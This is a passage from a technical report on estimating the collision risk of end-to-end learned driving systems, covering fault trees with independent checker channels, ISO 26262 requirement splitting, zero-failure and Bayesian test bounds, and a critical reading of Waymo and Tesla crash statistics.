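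In simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving, collisions fell by 95 per cent, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. These figures count any approach within five centimetres of an obstacle or the road edge as a collision. Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the fallback layer not limiting how close the car came to lane boundaries and not fully accounting for uncertainty about what other road users would do. They also tested the system on more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control about 7.9 per cent of the time, which is high for a safeguard, so its own driving needs testing too.

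A reduction of 95 per cent would satisfy the 9 per cent limit in the example, but an analyst can't apply it there because it covers only planning errors. The planner and the fallback layer used the same perception output, and the simulator took its objects from recordings of that output. Any vehicle that the perception software missed on the road would also have been missing from the simulation.

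The same restriction applies to the guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The paper reports a 15 per cent rise in task success. Developers can attach the guard to any end-to-end model that exposes its scene signals. It could prevent collisions like those in Look's simulations, where UniAD's planner drove into cars that UniAD had detected. If the model does not report the car, the guard receives no signal that the path is unsafe.

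Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *The Safety Shell*, their survey of checking designs. They point out that a checker cannot detect errors in a world model (a description of the surroundings) that it shares with the planner. This matters because, in a study of test drives they cite, 69 per cent of interruptions to automated driving came from functional insufficiencies and only 14 per cent from faults. A second copy of the same software would not help either, because both copies would miss the same vehicle.

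### A checker with its own perception

To catch a path into a vehicle that the model has missed, the checker must detect the vehicle itself. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a safety layer that does this with lidar and a conventional algorithm. The layer does not have to recognise what an obstacle is, only that something is there. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

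y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. From this limit, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can still stop for any obstacle covered by the guarantee.

The guarantee suits the running example because a stationary vehicle is much taller than a piece of tyre on the road. It holds only under the stated conditions, so the fault tree needs an event for encounters outside them.

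The tree therefore includes a perception failure rate again, the rate at which the checker's perception misses a vehicle. Unlike the detectors inside end-to-end models, the checker's perception can have an interface, so engineers can define its misses and measure them on recordings. If the channels are independent, the checker may miss several vehicles in 100, whereas perception in the conventional tree could miss only 4 in a million. The difficulty now lies in the fourth condition, knowing when one circumstance makes both channels fail.

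### Stopping the car or switching to another driver

A checker also needs a fallback for when it rejects a path. The simplest is to stop the car, but Hanselaar and colleagues argue that a car standing in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is not in a safe state. The fault tree therefore needs a separate event for a fallback stop that leads to a collision, at least on fast roads.

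The alternative is a complete second driving system that can continue the journey, with an arbiter that decides which system controls the car. The Safety Shell is such a design for two or more systems. It tests every system's path against every system's world model and calculates how long the car could follow the path before only emergency braking would avoid an unreasonable risk. In the simulations, a path counted as safe if at least 1.9 seconds remained. Below that, the arbiter looked for a safe path from another system but gave the current one some time to correct itself before switching. If no other system offered a safe path and only 0.4 seconds remained, the arbiter started emergency braking.

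Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with simpler designs in ten types of test at 29 to 90 kilometres an hour. They inserted errors such as a missed vehicle, a pedestrian in the wrong position or a pedestrian who wasn't there. In one test, one system missed a pedestrian in the lane while the other missed a vehicle in the next lane, so the car could detect both only by combining the two systems. The Safety Shell was at least as safe as the simpler designs and kept the car driving more often.

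This is good evidence about how to arrange the channels, but it gives no number for the AND gate because the researchers chose when each system would fail. They also assumed that every system correctly predicted, up to three seconds ahead, how the objects it had detected would move, which they say probably makes the simpler safety channels look better than they are. A monolithic model would fit the design only in part, because the other systems could check its path but it has no reliable record of objects to check theirs against.

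Mobileye's arrangement of a primary, a guardian and a fallback channel separates the tasks more clearly. The primary channel proposes a solution, the guardian judges whether it is valid, and the fallback channel takes over if the guardian rejects it. A dangerous result then has three minimal cut sets:

- The primary channel is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary channel is wrong and so is the fallback channel.
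- The guardian rejects a correct solution and the fallback channel is wrong.

The system fails only if at least two of its three channels (primary, guardian and fallback) fail. If each channel fails independently on one demand in 1,000, any given pair fails together on one demand in a million, and the three possible pairs add up to 3 in a million. The analyst can treat a learned model as the primary channel without knowing its internal structure, but needs failure rates for both the guardian's judgement and the fallback channel.

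### Looking for shared causes

Engineers can search for common-cause failures before they have enough data to measure them. The usual candidates are these:

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both channels | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Low sun or dirt spoils the images that both use | Blank or blur each camera and compare the reactions; use lidar or radar for the checker |
| Training data | Overturned lorries are missing from both datasets | Compare the sources and labels; try both channels on the same rare objects |
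| Weather | Heavy rain weakens cameras and lidar together | Calculate joint failures separately for each kind of weather |
| Computer | A crash, delay or power failure stops both | Provoke such faults; use separate chips and power supplies |

Using different sensors removes only some of these causes. In the glare example above, a lidar checker that missed 1 per cent of vehicles in glare, instead of 30 per cent, would bring the total below 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if engineers trained its detector on recordings from the same cars, its training data could still lack the same rare vehicles as the model's. Separate training images don't guarantee independent errors either, since the errors of Gottschalk and colleagues' networks remained strongly correlated. A conventional algorithm that only looks for solid objects needs no training data, so it can't share gaps in that data with the model.

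A camera monitor, such as Tesla's software for detecting degraded visibility, can reduce the camera problem, but it can also miss the degradation, so that failure becomes another event in the tree.

It also helps to look deliberately for reasons to doubt that the channels are independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, call reasons for doubting a claim "defeaters" and build them into the safety case. One defeater for the claim that two channels fail independently would be that both teams used the same labelled recordings. The manufacturer then has to answer it with evidence or give the independence claim less weight.

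Near failures provide more data than collisions. If the checker tends to be late detecting vehicles in the same encounters where the model brakes late, the two probably share a cause, even if they have not yet both failed completely in the same test. Engineers can then split the tree by that circumstance, as they would for any other driving situation.

### Unnecessary braking as a second top event

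A checker that can brake the car can also brake it unnecessarily, which can lead to a collision from behind. In the separate tree for these collisions, the two channels' false alarms go under an OR gate, because a false alarm in either channel is enough to brake the car. Missed vehicles go under an AND gate because they lead to a collision only if both channels fail.

Unnecessary braking by the checker can cancel its benefit. In the example, an independent checker prevents about 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. If it brakes hard without cause once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those brakings leads to a rear-end collision, it adds 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, about as many as it prevents. To keep these added collisions to 10⁻⁷ per hour, it can brake without cause at most once in 10,000 hours, or once in 360 million decisions if it tests ten paths a second.

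SafetyNet shows that unnecessary caution can take the form of slow driving as well as hard braking. In simulation, adding the fallback layer cut uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, from 312.8 to 24.2 events per 1,000 miles, but raised passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent, from 213.9 to 277.0 events. The researchers counted the car as passive if it was more than five metres per second slower than the recorded human-driven car and had fallen behind it. They consider this increase a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. For the second tree, an analyst would also need to know how often such slow driving leads to a collision from behind, which the study did not measure.

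One way to reduce false alarms is to make the planner avoid any area that either channel marks as occupied. According to Hanselaar and colleagues, this removes most sudden stops for nonexistent objects, but the car drives more cautiously throughout.

Bansal and colleagues instead let the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer finds a path unsafe, it sends the violated limits back to the learned layer, which generates a new path. The safety layer overrides the learned layer only if the new path is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues prove that this keeps the original guarantee, provided the safety check is sound and a safe action is always available.

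They also let the safety layer use the learned layer's lane boundaries, provided that the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. An analyst should be more careful with a monolithic model, because both outputs may come from the same internal features. Glare that hides a vehicle might also shift the lane boundary, and the checker could then treat the vehicle as outside the lane.

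A vote among three channels limits both kinds of error, since no single channel can cause or prevent braking. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* works through an example in which at least two of three sensors must detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the framework estimates their failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The sum over the three pairs is

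(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A test of the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to give the same estimate, so the vote reduces the data needed a hundredfold. The calculation, described in the framework as a first analysis, assumes that a camera, a lidar and a radar fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 defeated two sensors together, the true failure rate would be about ten times higher than the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case.

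### Channels in BMW, Mobileye and NVIDIA systems

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 applies the idea of voting in a production car by using separate safety constraints for each sensor channel. The checking part does not depend on how the main planner works, so a developer could in principle replace the planner with a learned model.

Mobileye uses two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each builds a full model of the car's surroundings, and the company has built test cars that drive with only one of the two. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says a car with independent channels can continue safely when one fails, while a car that merges its sensor data early has to stop driving immediately.

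NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end model with a complete conventional stack for perception, prediction and planning, as shown in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025). After safety guardrails, the car's controls receive either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The conventional stack has its own safety-certified perception, according to NVIDIA's page on its driving software, so it can in principle detect a vehicle that the learned model has missed. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with this system. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the redundancy as covering sensing, planning and execution.

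NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the car chooses between the two stacks in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). A "policy and safety evaluator" assesses whether the end-to-end model, Alpamayo, can handle the situation safely. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator's confidence is high enough. Otherwise the car returns to the conventional stack, which took six or seven years to build and which Huang called simpler, safer and fully traceable.

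The evaluator plays the same role as Mobileye's guardian, and the same three cut sets apply. The most worrying is the one in which the evaluator accepts a wrong path. None of these NVIDIA sources gives a failure rate for the evaluator or measures how often both stacks fail together, so an analyst cannot yet quantify the AND gate. In the CLA, a supervising driver is a further safeguard.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested failure monitors for a planning model and a lane-mapping model. Simple monitors that used only the visible state of the car and the models' outputs performed better than monitors that read the models' internal values. Adding internal values to the simple monitors brought no statistically clear gain. The result covers only two research models, but it supports treating the model as a closed box and putting the effort into a separate checking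 channel.

The two NVIDIA stacks may also share computers. Huang said the current car has two Orin chips. NVIDIA says its newer Halos operating system has a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls. This layer addresses the computer row in the table of shared causes, but not glare or rain.

### What Nissan has said about its cars with Wayve

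Nissan will combine the Wayve AI Driver with its own collision-avoidance technology, Ground Truth Perception. It began demonstrating the combination in Tokyo in September 2025 (Nissan, 2025). According to Nissan's *Next-generation ProPILOT*, the prototypes have 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. Wayve's software processes the camera images. The lidar, a key part of Ground Truth Perception, detects objects farther away than the cameras can. Just Auto reports Nissan's claim that Ground Truth Perception dramatically improves collision avoidance.

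A lidar system that could brake the car regardless of the path Wayve's model proposed would be a checker with its own perception. Nissan does not say in its public descriptions whether Ground Truth Perception works this way. The lidar data might instead go into Wayve's model, or the two systems might share a final planner. Until Nissan or Wayve explains the connection, an outside analyst should not draw an AND gate between the two systems. The driver's supervision still counts as a check, because Nissan describes the product as driver assistance that requires constant monitoring.

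### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has its own rule for crediting two channels. It grades safety requirements by integrity level from A to D, with the strictest development methods for D. The grade below A, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. A manufacturer may split a level D requirement between two channels as C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

The channels must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself. Engineers examine independence with a dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could defeat both channels. NVIDIA says in its safety report that it uses this analysis together with fault trees. Two copies of the same software do not normally count as independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Splitting the requirement does not change the limit on random hardware failures for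 the whole function.

For a learned model, the most practical split is QM for the model and D for the checker. The manufacturer then doesn't have to develop the model to a high integrity level, but the checker must meet the full requirement. This is feasible for a steering limiter, but a checker that enforces "do not drive into a stationary vehicle" needs perception developed to level D. Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards bar safety layers from using information from learned components that nobody can verify, so a conventional lidar detector is a more likely candidate than a second neural network.

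Splitting the requirement as B and B would ease the demands on the checker, but the learned model would have to meet level B. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains why this is difficult: under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify. The paper's example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre. Engineers can improve the perception system, but intensive testing will always find cases that violate the requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the methods to AI, but assumes that the vehicle's risk target has already been divided into requirements for the AI component. With a monolithic model, an analyst can set such requirements only for the proposed path as a whole.

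Even a valid split of the integrity level between two channels does not justify multiplying their failure rates. Integrity levels concern malfunctions and the care taken to prevent them, not functional insufficiencies. Two channels could satisfy ISO 26262 and still both fail in the same snowstorm, so the analyst has to measure what share of the model's failures the checker misses.

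## Estimating the failure rate of the whole system from driving data

An analyst who cannot divide a learned model into parts needs a failure rate for the whole model, or for the model and its checking channel together. This rate has to come from data on how the complete driving system behaves on roads, on test tracks or in simulation. Road data are the most direct evidence, and a short calculation gives the amount needed.

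### The zero-failure bound

If collisions happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, engineers who observe T hours of driving without a collision can state with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below about 3/T. This is because the probability of driving T hours without a collision is e^(−λT), which falls to about 5 per cent when λT equals 3. A rate of 3/T or higher would therefore produce a collision-free record at most about one time in 20. Similarly, n encounters without a failure support a limit of about 3/n failures per demand.

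The running example allows the model 9 × 10⁻⁸ collisions with stationary vehicles per hour. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 33 million hours, or 1.7 billion kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. The equivalent limit per demand is 9 × 10⁻⁶, which requires about 333,000 representative encounters. At one encounter every 100 hours, collecting them also takes 33 million hours, so counting encounters doesn't reduce the driving needed on public roads. It helps only if engineers can produce encounters faster, for instance on a test track, and can show that the staged encounters resemble real ones.

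A collision during the test does not refute the claim, but more driving is then necessary to support it:

| Collisions during the test | Hours needed | Distance at 50 km/h | Demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 million | 1.7 billion km | 333,000 |
| 1 | 53 million | 2.6 billion km | 527,000 |
| 2 | 70 million | 3.5 billion km | 700,000 |
| 3 | 86 million | 4.3 billion km | 862,000 |

A model's true collision rate also has to be well below the limit for the model to be likely to pass the shortest test. If the rate is half the limit, the model has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 33 million hours without a collision. If it is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent.

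A large fleet can now cover these distances. Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD by late April 2026, according to Electrek. At that rate, they cover 1.7 billion kilometres in about 36 days. It is harder to show that those kilometres meet the assumptions behind the bound.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that the failure rate is constant. The estimate can still hold if the rate varies from hour to hour, as long as later use has the same mix of easy and difficult hours as the test, so a test that runs from April to August does not support a claim about the failure rate in January.

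Failures must also be independent. Ten cars that pass the same broken-down lorry within an hour provide ten encounters but little more information than one. *Article 39*, a collection of studies that Tesla compiled for approval in Europe, describes 611 drives in which test drivers took FSD along six fixed city routes. They recorded about 233,000 tests, such as passing through an intersection or yielding at a crosswalk, and no safety-critical events. If all the tests were independent, the rate of such events would be below one in 78,000. But each drive included about 380 tests, so the six routes may contain only some 2,300 different places. If repeating a place added no information, the bound would be one in 770. The actual bound is between these two, because the traffic changes from one drive to the next.

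Third, the driving data must represent the conditions in which the system will later be used. In the earlier glare example, the model failed 6.6 times per million demands overall, but only 2.7 times per million without the glare encounters. If drivers switch the system off whenever the sun is low, even a billion kilometres of their data will support only the lower figure.

Finally, the software must stay the same. A new version may behave differently anywhere, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every update.

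### The Dutch record of 24 million kilometres

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026. In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The zero-failure bound for this record is one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres. At 50 kilometres an hour, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour, about 70 times the limit for the model in the running example.

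The comparison is rough because RDW does not define a relevant incident, and Tesla's own count suggests that the definition matters. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres of customer driving with FSD in five European countries, including the Netherlands, between 10 April and 24 August. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would contain 2.8 collisions on average, with a 6 per cent chance of none. Dutch drivers may have been lucky or safer than those in the other four countries, or RDW may not consider every collision relevant.

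Two fatal crashes in the United States show how difficult the classification can be. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in both, a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. A count of collisions in which the Tesla drives into something would leave out both crashes, although they belong in the second fault tree, which covers unnecessary braking. Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped in its reports to the authorities, so an outside analyst cannot tell whether the system stopped them.

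### What supervised driving measures

The Dutch bound applies to the car and its driver together. If the driver corrects a share c of the model's dangerous errors, the bound on the model alone is 1/(1 − c) times weaker:

| Share of errors the driver corrects | Upper bound on the model's own dangerous errors |
|---|---|
| None | one per 8 million km |
| 90% | one per 800,000 km |
| 99% | one per 80,000 km |
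| 99.9% | one per 8,000 km |

These are upper bounds, so the model may be far better than they suggest. But the same clean record could come from a model that is nearly ready to drive alone or from one that would soon crash without help.

To separate the model's contribution from the safety driver's, engineers have to judge what would have happened without each intervention. On Tesla's six fixed routes, the safety driver intervened in about 2,270 of the 233,000 tests. By Tesla's criteria, the driver considered each of these interventions necessary to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla lists none of them as safety-critical. If one in 100 of them had prevented a collision, the model alone would have crashed about once in 10,000 tests. Replaying the interventions in simulation can help engineers make this judgement, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts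 the behaviour of other road users.

Drivers also choose when to use the system, and one who dislikes a certain junction can take over before reaching it. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any time in the preceding five seconds, which covers most last-moment takeovers. But if the driver takes over ten seconds before the junction and crashes there, the collision counts as manual driving. This correctly describes who was driving, but it leaves the difficult junction out of the FSD record.

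Tesla argues that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent a system whose safety also depends on driver monitoring, driver education and warnings. This is reasonable for the supervised product. An analyst can use the combined rate at which the model errs and the driver does not correct it, instead of multiplying two uncertain probabilities. However, this combined rate cannot replace the model's own error rate in the fault tree for a driverless car.

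### The limits of black-box testing

Black-box testing judges a system by its inputs and outputs, without using knowledge of its internal structure. Computer scientists worked out its statistical limits long before end-to-end driving. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that may fail at most once in 10⁷ to 10⁹ hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing that software meets the stricter limit takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. They also rejected combining several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because testers would first have to show that the programs fail independently, which is just as infeasible at such low rates. Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation for neural networks leads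 to the same obstacle.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer knows nothing else about the system and it has run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another x hours without failure is about

t / (t + x)

When x equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a million hours without failure therefore has about an even chance of completing the next million without one. Claiming a higher probability requires other kinds of evidence, such as evidence about the design or earlier products.

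By late July 2026, Tesla's FSD had covered 41.9 million kilometres of European motorway without a major collision, according to 金融界's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data. By the formula, the chance of a collision in the next 23.6 million kilometres was about one in three. Alvarez reports three motorway collisions in 65.5 million kilometres by 24 August. If both counts use the same definition, all three happened in those 23.6 million kilometres. The zero-failure bound of one collision per 14 million kilometres was still correct, since the rate over the full 65.5 million was about one per 22 million.

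*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this kind of calculation to automated cars. The US traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car's rate is no higher would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

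Weast also considered tens of billions of miles infeasible, and added that a mileage total means little if nobody knows when, where and in what conditions the cars drove. His first point is now out of date, because Tesla's customers, at 29 million miles a day, drive 8.8 billion miles in about ten months, but his second still holds. Those miles are also supervised, and few of them are likely to come from any single version of the software.

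### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference combines what they believed before a test (the prior) with the test result. The usual method requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and in safety work nobody can justify that much detail. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in 2011, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to road tests of automated vehicles in 2019. Engineers state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

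Suppose that, before any road test, engineers are 90 per cent confident that the model fails on at most one demand in a million. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it fails on at most 9 per million, the limit in the running example. In the least favourable case, there are only two possibilities:

- With probability 0.9, the failure rate is exactly 1 per million, the worst value their statement allows.
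- With probability 0.1, it is just above 9 per million, the violation of the limit that is hardest to detect.

After n demands without a failure, their confidence that the model meets the limit is

0.9 × e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.9 × e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−9n/1,000,000))

This reaches 95 per cent at about 93,000 demands. The zero-failure bound required 333,000, so the prior evidence replaces nearly three-quarters of the testing. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence:

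| Initial confidence that the model fails at most once per million demands | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 368,000 |
| 80% | 195,000 |
| 90% | 93,000 |

With an initial confidence of 50 per cent, the Bayesian method requires more testing than the zero-failure bound. However, the 95 per cent in the zero-failure bound means that a system that exceeds its failure limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular system meets its limit.

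A single failure reduces the engineers' guaranteed confidence in the limit to zero. Their statement allows a failure rate of exactly zero, and the least favourable prior would put the whole 90 per cent there, but one failure rules that rate out. To avoid this loss of confidence, they can also state a level that the model's failure rate is certainly not below, such as one failure per billion demands.

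The main difficulty is justifying the 90 per cent prior confidence. For a modular car, it could come from separate tests of perception and planning. The developers of a monolithic model have to rely on track tests, simulation, the record of earlier versions and the quality of their development process. None of these translates directly into a probability, and a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to choose a number that makes the remaining test affordable. An assessor should ask for the evidence behind the prior and repeat the calculation with a lower confidence. The road test must still be representative, because the inference is conservative only about the prior.

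### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has published the largest set of driverless data. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers, using a standard 95 per cent interval for rare events (the exact Poisson interval). Applying the same method to the crash counts implied by its figures gives these ranges:

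| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | about 13 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 1.06 |

Waymo's crash rate was 82 to 95 per cent lower than that of human drivers, depending on the outcome measured, and none of the uncertainty intervals comes close to the human rate. The counts include every crash of the given severity in which the Waymo car made contact, regardless of fault.

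The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage statistics for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Location matters because human injury rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles.

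Waymo's comparison with human drivers still has weaknesses. The mileage statistics are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents present traffic fairly but is a low standard for a machine. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it is based on about three crashes, and Waymo counts a crash in that category only once it has the police report. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately.

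Even this record of 437 million kilometres is too short for the fault tree in the running example, which requires 1.7 billion. The published crash categories don't match the top event either. The closest is front-to-rear crashes, which includes both crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle and crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car. This category shows one of the smallest improvements, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, and makes up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A fault tree analyst would want to know how many of the 88 followed unnecessary braking.

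The record also provides little evidence about another company's design. The rates come from a particular combination of cameras, radar, lidar, a learned model, an onboard layer that checks every path, and staff who can advise the car remotely, operating on certain streets in cities without much snow. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed, so a developer with a camera-only model and no separate checker cannot claim any part of the result. Even for Waymo's own next release the evidence is indirect, because the totals combine many software versions. Waymo therefore uses the comparison to confirm its earlier safety decisions, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

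### Tesla's figures and their comparison groups

Tesla has far more data, nearly all of it from supervised driving. In the figures that 金融界 reported in July 2026, US cars with FSD engaged had one major collision per 5.5 million miles, meaning one in which an airbag or a similar restraint fired. How good this looks depends on the comparison. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the figures for the two groups with the highest crash rates:

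| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 | 8.3 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.5 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and lane departure avoidance.

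The comparison with the average driver has drawn the most criticism. According to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Claims Journal, 2026), researchers told Reuters that Tesla compares airbag crashes in its own cars with a national rate that includes far milder crashes, and that the average US vehicle is much older than the average Tesla. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also showed such figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. On one slide, Tesla claimed that cars with FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver.

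Tesla says it calculates the national rate by dividing the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. It chose these crashes because they are the closest match to its own definition in the available government data. But if two cars collide and only one needs towing, the national figure includes both, even if no airbag deployed in either, whereas Tesla counts one of its cars only if that car's own restraints deployed. Waymo's human baseline gives an idea of the effect, with 1.61 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, but only 1.06 in which one deploys in the driver's own. Including crashes without any airbag deployment would widen the gap further.

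The effect of vehicle age is harder to estimate. Tesla's cars without active safety features are mostly early models, and they have major collisions 2.6 times as often as its newer ones. Insurance data suggest a smaller effect. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re that Waymo cites, Waymo's property damage claims were 88 per cent below those of all human-driven cars and 86 per cent below those of human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021. The newer cars therefore had about a seventh fewer claims than human-driven cars overall. Most such claims involve minor damage, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

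Tesla itself calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. Tesla's *Article 39* breaks it down by type of road for January to October 2025, in major collisions per million miles in North America:

| Type of road | FSD (95% interval) | Manual with active safety features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 (0.099–0.139) | 0.213 | 45% |
| Main roads | 0.144 (0.096–0.207) | 0.459 | 69% |
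| Urban collector roads | 0.383 (0.327–0.447) | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access roads | 0.597 (0.441–0.789) | 0.999 | 40% |

The breakdown by road type matters because drivers use FSD mostly on the safest roads. Motorways account for 63 per cent of FSD miles but only 46 per cent of manual miles. Across all roads, FSD appears 2.5 times as safe as manual driving. If the manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads, they would have had about 750 major collisions, against 382 with FSD, which reduces the ratio to 2.0.

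Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose, as an extreme example, that difficult conditions make up 10 per cent of driving but cause half of all collisions, and that drivers never use FSD in them. FSD would then appear 1.8 times as safe as manual driving even if it made no difference. Real drivers are probably less consistent, so their choice of when to use FSD may not explain the whole advantage, but nobody can say how much of it that choice does explain.

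The newest European data have the same problem and a much smaller sample. Alvarez reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, from which Tesla calculates a 4.1-fold advantage for FSD. Over the same distance and mix of motorways and other roads as FSD, manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions, which reduces the advantage to 3.4-fold. With only 12 FSD collisions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.5. Emergency braking was 13.8 times less frequent with FSD, so using it as a substitute for collisions would have overestimated the benefit about fourfold.

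Tesla's engineers have also driven 0.8 to 1.0 million miles in Europe with FSD (the company's totals differ) without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. That distance is only enough to support an upper limit of about one such collision per 300,000 miles. The same programme recorded no collisions in almost 2 million miles of manual driving, so the FSD record does not distinguish the system from a careful professional driver.

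Data on Tesla's driverless cars are still scarce. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, estimates that the cars drove nearly 2 million miles through September 2026 and counts 24 crashes in reports to the US regulator. These reports include minor contacts that human drivers would rarely report to the police, so the total does not show that the cars are less safe than human drivers, as the title claims. One of the crashes led to hospital treatment. One such crash in 2 million miles is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, or from roughly Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes to 13 times the human rate. According to Motorhead, remote operators were driving the car in three of the 24 crashes, so these figures do not describe the learned model alone.

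## Keeping evidence valid after retraining and using simulation

Driving data describe the software version that produced them, so after each update an analyst has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Avoiding updates is also unsafe, because traffic changes. Pitale and colleagues propose over-the-air model updates as part of the remedy for outdated training data.

### What an update invalidates

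Retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour anywhere. Updating one module of a modular car can also invalidate evidence about the other modules, although engineers often assume that it affects only the evidence about the module they changed. In the conventional fault tree for the running example, perception misses 4 vehicles per million demands and planning fails to brake for another 4. Suppose that a better detector finds three of the four missed vehicles, but reports them too late for the planner to stop. Perception failures fall to 1 and planning failures rise to 7, so the total is still 8. Engineers who update the perception row but leave the planning row at 4 will calculate a total of 5.

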